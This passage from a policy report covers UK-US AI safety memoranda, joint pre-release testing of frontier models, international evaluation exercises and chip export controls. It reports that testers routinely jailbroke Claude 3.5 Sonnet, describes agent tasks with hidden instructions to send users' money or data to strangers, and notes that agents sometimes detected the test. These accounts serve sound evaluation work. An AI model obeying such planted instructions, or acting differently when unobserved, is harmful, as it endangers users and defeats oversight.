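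Failure to report is also a possible explanation, because the reporting system works poorly. In June 2026, *International Commitments*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the State Department's reports to Congress were late and incomplete and that some published information was hard to find. The department accepted five of GAO's seven recommendations. Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, notes that the department reported 311 binding agreements and qualifying instruments between October 2023 and March 2025, a period in which the AI memorandum was signed. Lawfare's publisher is suing the department for missing publication deadlines and failing to publish some texts. On 31 August 2026, a federal judge let most of the case proceed.

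A simpler way for Congress to get the AI memorandum is for one of the four committee leaders to request it in writing, which makes it a qualifying instrument even if Commerce considers it minor. The senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee made such a request in April 2025 for arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the State Department handed over the diplomatic notes the following month.

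The published reports also show how little law supports these instruments. The Congressional Research Service found that, for every qualifying instrument through July 2026, the State Department cited only the president's constitutional power to represent the country in foreign affairs. The department cited the same power for an understanding with Iran and for one on countering foreign disinformation. No statute obliges a later president to continue any instrument that rests on this power alone.

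### How common these agreements are

Until 2023 nobody had counted American non-binding agreements. Bradley and colleagues built two databases, using public sources and freedom of information requests to more than twenty agencies, three of which they had to sue. They collected more than 800 joint statements and more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements from 34 agencies. The Defense Department had the most formal agreements, with 540, and the Commerce Department had 128. These figures are minimums, because the Defense Department alone had identified about 6,000 documents that might fall within the request and had produced only several hundred.

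Formal non-binding agreements became more common over the period studied, especially from the late 2000s, while binding executive agreements declined. President Clinton signed an average of 257 executive agreements a year, and President Obama signed 148. Almost all the officials interviewed said their agencies were relying more on non-binding texts, and specialists in other countries reported the same trend.

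The AI memoranda fit the usual pattern. Of the formal agreements, 57% provided for regulatory cooperation and 53% for exchanging information. Many looked like treaties, with numbered articles and clauses on amendment or withdrawal. The study compared agreements that expressly state they are non-binding with those that do not.

| Wording or clause | Expressly non-binding agreements | Other non-binding agreements |
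|---|---|---|
| "Will" | 66% | 71% |
| "Shall" | 31% | 56% |
| "Enter into force" | 2% | 31% |
| Dispute resolution | 19% | 28% |
| Process for amendments | 72% | 49% |
| Termination or withdrawal | 84% | 51% |

The word "will" is almost useless as a guide to whether an agreement is binding, because it is about equally common in both groups. "Enter into force" is much more informative, and the ICJ gave weight to such a clause in the Somali case. Withdrawal clauses are more common in the expressly non-binding group, so the six months' notice in Australia's memoranda with Canada and Singapore is no sign that they are treaties. The percentages also imply that only about two in five agreements expressly state that they are non-binding, so the UK-US memorandum would be in the majority if it lacked such a statement.

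Agencies prefer non-binding texts mainly because they are quick and easy to make. A binding agreement needs State Department approval before negotiations start. An official at the Federal Trade Commission said that for a non-binding one, the agency emails the department's treaty office, which approves the draft or perhaps suggests changing "shall" to "intend to". Limits on what the foreign partner can sign may be another reason. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that agencies in Canada, Australia and other common-law countries can sign only non-binding arrangements with their American counterparts, and that a binding agreement would have to go to a higher level and could take years.

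Hathaway, in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, a presentation published by the Council of Europe, adds that the non-binding form suits fast-moving technology and continuing exchanges of information. If one institute stops sharing its results, the other can stop too, and neither loses a large upfront investment. This reasoning works for exchanging test methods, but less well when one side must invest heavily first, as Britain did when it built a testing institute that depends on American models.

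Hathaway also describes ways governments misuse non-binding agreements, such as using them to avoid democratic scrutiny or failing to make clear to a partner that the text is non-binding. The second problem is one reason the International Law Commission added non-binding agreements to its programme in 2023, with the French lawyer Mathias Forteau leading the work. The Commission is preparing draft conclusions that would guide governments and courts on how to distinguish binding from non-binding agreements and what legal effects the non-binding ones can have. The United States has an interest in keeping that guidance limited. It told the Commission in 2025 that such instruments let governments cooperate "with minimal procedural or other requirements".

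### What a memorandum cannot do

A memorandum cannot provide public money, which only Congress or Parliament can grant. This is one reason agencies choose the form. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told Bradley and colleagues that most of its foreign agreements are non-binding because it often has no dedicated funding and must be free to stop if its budget is cut. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), even that much larger memorandum does not commit either government to specific funding. The Federal Aviation Administration insists on a binding agreement whenever it exchanges money or staff with a foreign partner, because it wants to recover its costs and protect its employees from liability. The AI institutes, which also hope to exchange staff, may need additional agreements for the same reason.

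A memorandum also cannot change a statute. In Britain, even a treaty has no effect in domestic law until Parliament legislates, and a memorandum, unlike a treaty, does not bind the government internationally. If American export law required a licence to send a model or its technical details to a foreign tester, the memorandum would not remove that requirement.

Companies are not parties to these memoranda and have no obligations under them. If OpenAI refused to give UK AISI a model, it would not break any promise to the British government under the memorandum, and UK AISI could not use the memorandum in court to obtain the model.

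A memorandum cannot bind a later government. In 1919 Robert Lansing, the US secretary of state, told senators that an understanding with Japan on China would last only "as long as the President and the State Department want to continue that policy". President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, less than three years after the Obama administration concluded it as a non-binding agreement. Non-binding agreements can survive a change of government if the new one finds them useful. William Howard Taft called the Roosevelt administration's informal arrangement on jurisdiction at the ends of the Panama Canal "revocable at will", but later presidents continued to observe it. The governments that signed the UK-US AI memorandum have both left office, and their successors chose to continue the cooperation.

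### What it can still do

A memorandum gives officials political permission to cooperate. A scientist at UK AISI who wants to spend a month on a joint test, or send unpublished test questions to Washington, can point to a text that a minister signed. The memorandum gives the institute no new legal powers, but it makes the existing ones easier for officials to use.

Governments can use existing powers to carry out much larger commitments. The Obama administration waived sanctions on Iran under authority Congress had already granted, and it pursued its non-binding emissions target under the Paris climate agreement with regulations based on existing statutes. An American government that wanted to guarantee British testers early access could seek a similar legal basis, for example by writing access for allied institutes into its contracts with AI developers. The contract would oblige the company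 to cooperate, and the memorandum would be the officials' reason for including that requirement.

A memorandum also sets expectations about confidentiality, contact points and the kind of help a partner may ask for. Non-binding agreements sometimes lead to binding ones, as when two declarations on the Baltic Sea led to a 1992 convention on its marine environment. US Justice Department officials told Bradley and colleagues that the department uses non-binding antitrust agreements to build trust with newer partners, and may later replace them with binding ones.

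A government that thinks its partner has broken a commitment might still make a legal argument based on good faith or estoppel. Estoppel prevents a state from going back on a clear statement when another state has relied on it and been harmed as a result. Some scholars think estoppel could give a non-binding commitment legal force, but Bradley and colleagues note that national practice has not established this. Good faith is a weaker basis because the ICJ has held that it governs how states perform existing obligations but does not create new ones.

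In *Bolivia v. Chile* (2018), Bolivia argued that Chile had to negotiate over giving it access to the Pacific because Chile had shown itself willing to talk in decades of statements, diplomatic notes and joint declarations. The ICJ found that none of these created a duty to negotiate. It rejected the estoppel argument because Bolivia had not shown that it had changed its position to its own detriment in reliance on Chile's statements. It also found no general rule that a state's legitimate expectations create obligations for another state.

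Britain would have had an even weaker case against the White House's request of September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic hold back new models from UK AISI. Britain had spent heavily on an institute that needs early access to American models, so it might have shown that it relied on promises of access to its detriment. But those promises had come from the companies, and the published summary contains no statement by the US government that the companies would be free to keep them. Britain would also have had no obvious court to go to. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so the Court could have heard the case only with American consent or under a treaty giving it jurisdiction over the dispute.

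## How joint testing is done

A joint test of an unreleased model starts when the company that owns it grants access. Two institutes examine the same version at about the same time, compare their findings and report them to the company before release. The best-documented example is the test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024, about six months after Britain and the United States signed their memorandum. CAISI was then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI).

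### From access to publication

Anthropic gave both institutes access to the model for a limited period before releasing it on 22 October 2024. In their technical report on the test, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that they planned to test more extensively after release, as far as their agreements with AI companies allowed.

US AISI and UK AISI agreed on four subjects: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each used its own tasks, and they advised each other on methods and on interpreting the results. For cyberattacks, US AISI used 40 challenges that anyone can download. UK AISI used 47, of which 32 were private. Private challenges are useful because a model's training data may include public ones and their solutions.

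For many tasks, the testers turned the model into an agent, a system that acts in steps and uses software tools. A program sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run. The program carries out the action on an isolated virtual computer, adds the result to a record of the exchange and sends the full record back to the model. This repeats until the model completes the task or reaches the step limit.

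Much of the work goes into making the test fair to the model. Staff first ran a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that held the model back. They corrected the prompts and the virtual computers, then ran the full set and found a few more bugs when they reviewed the results. In the later test of OpenAI's o1 model, problems remained after the full run, so staff made more corrections and ran everything again.

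The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release. NIST published the findings on 19 November, four weeks after the release, in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, which the British institute also posted. Anthropic had already mentioned the joint test in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, along with a separate assessment by METR, an independent evaluator.

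### Who may see the findings

The developer receives findings from both institutes. What the institutes may share with each other depends on national law and their contracts with the developer, according to the summary of the UK-US memorandum. The public sees only some of the findings. For example, UK AISI withheld its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the published biology results all come from the US institute.

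Other agencies of the same government may see more than the public does. In the o1 test, specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) read records of the model's attempts at the American cyber challenges and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and where the model was strong or weak. Their opinions made the results more useful, because a success rate alone does not show whether a real attacker would benefit. A company that gives a civilian science institute access to its model may therefore also be giving access to an intelligence agency's experts.

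UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes an essay in which the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should disclose a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive material, including questions about chemical or biological weapons, cyber tasks and details of successful jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse). Publishing this material could help attackers, or spoil the test if the questions ended up in later models' training data.

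### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The o1 test took place before OpenAI released the model in December 2024. It covered biology, cyberattacks and software development but not safeguards. In both tests the institutes compared the new model with existing ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge how much the new model added to what anyone could already use.

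| Model tested | Task | Institute | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40 public cyber challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | "Apprentice" cyber challenges | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |
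| o1 | 40 public cyber challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | "Technical non-expert" cyber challenges | UK | 79% | 90% |
| o1 | "Apprentice" cyber challenges | UK | 46% | 46% |

Some of these gaps are small. On the American cyber test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. NIST warns that small differences may fall within the margin of error.

The British apprentice scores also show how much results depend on the set-up. No model scored above 36% in the first test, but one of the same models scored 46% in the second, on challenges that UK AISI described in the same way. A change in the agent software or the number of attempts could produce such a shift. For o1, both institutes counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. When US AISI instead averaged over single attempts, o1's score fell from 45% to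 35%.

US AISI gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about practical biology research, and the model scored well below human experts on most of them. When the testers gave it software for working with DNA and protein sequences, it scored higher than the experts on questions about those sequences. Testing a model without such tools can therefore understate its abilities.

Both institutes got past the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI succeeded in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks, and UK AISI found that the public and private jailbreaks it tried worked routinely. NIST adds that other companies' models had shown the same weakness and that developers may have further protections outside the model.

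In both technical reports, the institutes warn against treating the results as a sign that a model is safe or ready for release. They had little time and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the scores may understate what the models could do. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) add that they tested an early version that had trouble using tools and lacked some of the protections planned for the public release.

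These figures are now out of date. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers tests since November 2023, models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average by 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. UK AISI kept testing frontier models through 2025. The White House's September 2026 request implies that OpenAI and Anthropic were still giving UK AISI models before release, and that American officials expected to test the same models.

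### The American access route since June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a new way for the US government to examine unreleased models. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order did not put CAISI, the foreign institutes' usual partner, in charge of the test.

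A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public release follows and may come much later.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this process because the director of the NSA helps write the standard and also makes the final decision on which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It also criticises the lack of public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish the criteria, though neither change would give a foreign institute a role.

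Participation is voluntary. Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or advance clearance for a model. The full title of Adam Conner's Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), nevertheless refers to a "de facto" licensing system. A company that sells to the government or needs export licences from it may find a request for testing hard to refuse.

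The agencies finished the framework on time. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that talks on the next steps had begun by 4 August. On the same day, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measurements or the starting date. The White House had still not published the framework in mid-October.

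For joint testing, the secrecy matters more than the 30 days. In 2024 UK AISI could read exactly which challenges US AISI had used and run them itself. It cannot do that with a classified test unless the US government shares it, perhaps through the two countries' existing intelligence channels. Conner points out that it is also unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments.

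### The Network's exercises

The Network, which began work in November 2024, is a group of ten government institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Unlike the UK-US tests, its joint exercises are mainly for members to learn how to test in the same way, and the scores are secondary.

| Exercise | Models | Institutes that ran models | Other named participants |
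|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | US, UK, Singapore | None named; other members gave input |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Singapore; Australia and Japan for one language each | Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, UK |
| July 2025 | Two for fraud and data leaks, two for cyber (names withheld) | Singapore, UK, Australia, EU, France, South Korea | Canada, Japan, Kenya |

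The pilot is the most instructive of the three because several institutes ran the same tests on one model, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports the results. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9% correct answers, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, although all three had given the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step. The teams exchanged their code and output logs and traced the differences to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long the model could reason before being cut off. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

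On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the American team's score was 82.7, the Singaporean team's 77.5 and the British team's 73.3. The differences came from the teams' instructions to the model, not from a bug this time. The Americans had told the model to reason before answering and had spent extra time improving their instructions, while the other two teams had used basic ones. Each score was correct for the instructions that produced it. A minister who received only the British or only the American score would not have known that a competent partner's result differed by almost ten points.

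US AISI also tested Llama in fourteen languages and found that it did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. Members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests, and the second exercise was designed around their participation. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' paper for the February 2025 Paris summit, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), lists Singapore, Japan and Britain as leaders of the second exercise. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

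The institutes examined whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran all the tests. Native speakers at the institutes then decided whether each answer was acceptable, and a third AI model judged the same answers so the institutes could see how far to trust an automated judge.

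On average, the human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The automated judge disagreed with the humans on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. It often accepted answers too readily when they included a warning. For example, it accepted an answer that gave practical advice on running a DNA test on a named person's hair and recommended a lawyer, which the human reviewer did not accept.

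Translation also caused problems. Canada's reviewers pointed out that a prompt meant to test copyright infringement used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright in Canada. Most languages had few reviewers, and the results came from a single run. Vij and colleagues also did not disclose which of the two models did better, so the scores can't help anyone choose between them.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes its two parts, one led by Singapore on fraud and data leaks and one led by Britain on cyberattacks. In Singapore's part, two agents worked in nine languages with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's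 money or data to a stranger. A third group was ambiguous, such as a request to email someone who shared a name with another contact.

The better agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other between 14% and 35%. These rates are much lower than in the second exercise, but they do not measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong in execution. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently outside it. The two automated judges disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

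In the cyber part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on public hacking challenges under different settings. The choice of challenges affected the success rate most. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), led to almost no additional successes. The agents had run into faults in the virtual computers in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may be too low. Higher "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, made one of the two models perform worse. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, but UK AISI's summary mistakenly names Model F, which could mislead anyone who uses the summary to choose settings.

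The United States did not take part in this exercise, although the testers used a version of one set of challenges that CAISI had prepared. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later published exercise.

Adan and colleagues examined who did what in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any of the exercises. Kenya's role grew from reviewing Kiswahili answers in the second exercise to writing ten new fraud tasks, and the tools for them, in the third. But Singapore ran those tasks and scored them by its own rules. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya was well placed to notice this in Kiswahili but had little control over the judges.

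Adan and colleagues conclude that each participant should get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. Published documents cannot show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Dividing the work is sensible when budgets are small, but an institute that has only done translation and review may be unable to repeat a test alone if its partners stop cooperating.

### From exercises to written guidance

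CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, and around that time they took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had done with their own names earlier that year. The members described the change as a new focus on the science of evaluation. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) adds the American aims of promoting innovation, reflecting American values and "counter[ing] authoritarian influence". Britain took over as coordinator for 2026. The narrower scientific mission probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

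The members published eight points of agreement on 13 February 2026, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. They agreed that evaluators should decide what to measure before they start and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. Evaluators should check their results for faults, for example by reading transcripts, and state how uncertain the results are. They should match the set-up to the purpose, whether that is to find the best a model can do or to see how it performs in normal use. Each evaluation should have its own description, with headline findings that a non-specialist can understand, and evaluators should consider other languages and cultures.

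Few experts would object to any of this. The members did not settle the harder questions of how much evaluators should share, what to test first when money is short, and whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm. They also had no agreed way to test a complete AI system, including its tools and filters, rather than just the model.

The first detailed guidance followed in July 2026, when members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul. The network wrote it for independent evaluators, including private firms, and built on an existing NIST draft. Several of its recommendations closely match problems in the exercises. Under the guidance, evaluators should always score outputs by the same criteria, but they may adapt the instructions to each model if they want to know the best it can do. That distinction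 would have explained the pilot's reading scores. Evaluators should also record each change they make and its effect, and check an automated judge against human judgments on a representative sample.

The guidance covers only automated tests, mainly of capabilities, that others have already designed. It leaves out tests of safeguards, most of the special problems of testing agents, and how to interpret results. US AISI and UK AISI relied heavily on agents and jailbreaks in their test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the Network's common method does not yet cover much of what a government would do with an unreleased model. The members plan to work on agents next.

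### What the cooperation has produced

Joint testing has most clearly improved testing methods. During the pilot, which took a few weeks of shared code and meetings, participants found an error in one institute's results that its staff might never have noticed alone. In later exercises, members learned when they could not trust automated judges. These gains remain even if a government leaves, because the methods are public.

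Joint testing has produced fewer shared findings about new models. The Network's exercises used mostly public tasks, and the models were either already available or not named by the members. The two UK-US tests of 2024 produced early information about unreleased models from two independent teams. Both teams tried jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their agreement strengthens that finding. They also used separate tasks, which let them test more but did not confirm each other's scores.

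It is harder to say what developers fixed. The dozens of vulnerabilities that Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention came from British testing in general, and it is unclear how many UK AISI found with American help. NIST's account of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test mentions no change that Anthropic made in response.

The published accounts of the 2024 tests do not connect the findings to a decision about release. Anthropic learned before 22 October that both institutes could get past its model's safeguards, and it released the model anyway. It may have judged its other protections sufficient, or made changes that nobody reported. The institutes had not claimed a say in the decision, and they told readers in a disclaimer not to draw conclusions about release from the results.

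A joint test can affect a release only if the company and the institutes agree beforehand which results would justify a delay. In a paper published alongside the Network's guidance, France's institute similarly advises evaluators with limited resources to first establish which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. The American framework of 2026 has a threshold, but it is classified, and its known function is to determine which models the government examines first.

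## How countries coordinate export controls

The main international arrangement on export controls is as non-binding as the AI memoranda, and its force comes from national law.

### From a shared list to an enforceable rule

Government experts first agree on a list of sensitive items. They define each item by technical measures, such as a laser's power or a machine tool's precision, so that a company can tell whether its product is on the list.

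Each government then adds the items to its own law. The United States puts them on its Commerce Control List, where every entry has a code that helps determine which destinations require a licence. Governments have some choice in how they do this. According to *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, an older guide to the American rules, the United States withdrew most of its licence exemptions for items classed as very sensitive on the international list, but kept a few for exports to the European Union, Japan and Canada.

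A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its own government and names the buyer and the intended use. Officials approve the application, refuse it or set conditions, such as a ban on resale. Customs officers and investigators look for companies that ship without a licence. A deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison in the United States and up to ten in Britain, though many cases end in a fine. In 2023 Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, agreed to pay $300 million for selling more than seven million drives to the Chinese company Huawei without licences.

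### The Wassenaar Arrangement and its predecessor

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the broadest export-control arrangement, covering conventional arms and dual-use (civilian and military) items. Its 42 members include the United States, Japan, most EU countries, India and Russia, but not China. Under its 1996 founding text, members agree to control everything on two common lists and make all joint decisions by consensus, so a single member can keep an item off the lists.

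However, no member can block another's exports. The decision to allow an export is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State", and members apply the controls under their own laws and at their own discretion. Even when two members control the same machine, one can refuse its export to a certain buyer while the other allows it.

The members try to limit this kind of undercutting by telling one another about refusals. For ordinary dual-use items, each government reports its refusals to non-members in summary form twice a year. For sensitive items, it reports each refusal separately, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. The notice names the intended buyer and gives the reason. A refusal doesn't oblige other members to refuse, but if one approves essentially the same sale within three years, it has to inform all the others within 60 days. The goods may have left by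 then, so the rule deters undercutting mainly by making it embarrassing. The refusal notices also help licensing officials, who can learn that another member has already refused a sale to an unfamiliar buyer.

These duties are much more exact than anything in the published AI memoranda, but they are not legally binding either. The WTO describes Wassenaar decisions as only "politically binding". Wassenaar has no court, and its small secretariat in Vienna cannot inspect or punish anyone.

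Members of the earlier Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) had more power over one another than Wassenaar members do. The United States and its allies set up COCOM in 1949 to keep military and industrial technology from the Soviet bloc. A government that wanted to sell a listed item to a target country had to ask the committee for an exception, and one objection could block it. Any member could also veto a change to the lists, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. NTI adds that Wassenaar has no such veto over list revisions, but this is hard to reconcile with the consensus rule in Wassenaar's founding text.

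COCOM was also informal and depended on national enforcement. In the 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment for milling quieter submarine propellers, despite the embargo. COCOM could not punish either company. The United States temporarily restricted imports from them, and Japan tightened its export law.

The members dissolved COCOM in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. They wanted the former Soviet-bloc states to join its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, and those states were unlikely to accept a veto over their exports. Wassenaar's founding text also rules out controls directed "against any state or group of states". Wassenaar has many more members than COCOM had, but they cannot veto each other's individual sales, and they lack the common opponent that made COCOM's veto acceptable.

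### Chip-making equipment: one understanding, three sets of rules

The most important controls for AI began outside Wassenaar. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It had consulted its allies but acted alone. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this "a major diplomatic gamble". American companies make much of the equipment, but the Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Tokyo Electron and other Japanese companies also make essential tools. If the Dutch and Japanese had kept selling to China, the controls would mostly have taken customers away from American companies.

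At a meeting with the United States on 27 January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict such exports too, according to Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023). Che reported in the South China Morning Post that the three governments did not disclose the details. Even less is public about this understanding than about the UK-US memorandum on AI safety, which has an official summary.

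The Netherlands and Japan hesitated to join the U.S. controls because they feared that foreign competitors would replace their companies in China, Emily Benson of CSIS said in The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China’s Access*. The Dutch had already stopped ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Washington also wanted limits on the slightly older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and its deal with the two countries covered at least some of them.

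Each government then wrote its own rules. The Dutch government published its plans on 9 March 2023 (A&O Shearman, *The Netherlands joins the U.S. in restricting semiconductor exports to China*), and Japan followed within weeks. Neither country's new licence requirement named China, and each government kept the final decision on licences.

| Date | Government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment |
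| January 2023 | All three | Unpublished understanding |
| July 2023 | Japan | Licence requirement for 23 types of equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licence requirement for certain DUV machines and other tools |
| October 2023 | United States | Controls extended to many more chips and tools |
| December 2024 | United States | New rules on foreign-made equipment |
| April 2026 | United States | Bill in Congress to make allies match American controls |

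National rules still differ, most of all on servicing. Chip-making machines need constant calibration and new parts. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, while the Netherlands' ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can still do so, even for machines that could not be sold to those factories today. Because the 2023 understanding is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether the Dutch and Japanese governments ever agreed to end this servicing.

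### American rules on foreign-made products

The United States can also try to control a Dutch or Japanese machine directly. Under its foreign direct product rules, an item made abroad needs an American licence if it is the direct product of certain American software or technology, or if it comes from a factory whose main equipment is such a product. A separate test is based on how much controlled American content a foreign product contains. Almost every advanced chip-making tool relies on American technology, so the United States can claim authority over most of the world's supply of these tools.

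The United States expanded these rules for China in October 2022, three months before the deal with Japan and the Netherlands. Japanese and Dutch negotiators therefore knew what Washington could do if the talks failed, though nobody has shown that this is why their countries agreed.

The United States extended its export controls to more chip-making equipment in December 2024. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the change brought more foreign-made items under American law. The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), exempts exports from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries. The exemption spares these allies from American licensing, but the United States can withdraw it by changing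 its own rule.

Members of Congress now want to use this pressure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act), a bipartisan bill of 2 April 2026, would require American officials to start talks at once with every ally that produces the equipment. They would ask each ally to ban sales to China and a few other countries, and to ban servicing at advanced Chinese factories. After 150 days, the officials would have to certify that the allies had adopted these controls or name those that had not. The United States would then apply its own controls to equipment from the named countries, either directly or by restricting the American components inside it. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that was taking concrete steps. They could lift the American controls once a country complied, but would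 have to reimpose them if it relaxed its rules.

ChinaTalk describes the MATCH Act's controls as almost permanent because no president could remove them alone, but the bill as introduced would expire after five years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* supports the bill, particularly its limits on servicing, because the machines already in China need maintenance to keep running.

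The Dutch government has fought the bill all year, even though it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, in June (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). In November it called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce the law if it passed. The government would also consider countermeasures with the EU, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that cites Reuters. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, sided with the Dutch, and The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML's China business* (2026) gives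 the EU's position as "agreed not imposed".

The MATCH Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed the chip measures for the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego thought the act too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027 (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). On 8 December a senior House Republican released a defence bill that included it. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said this version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

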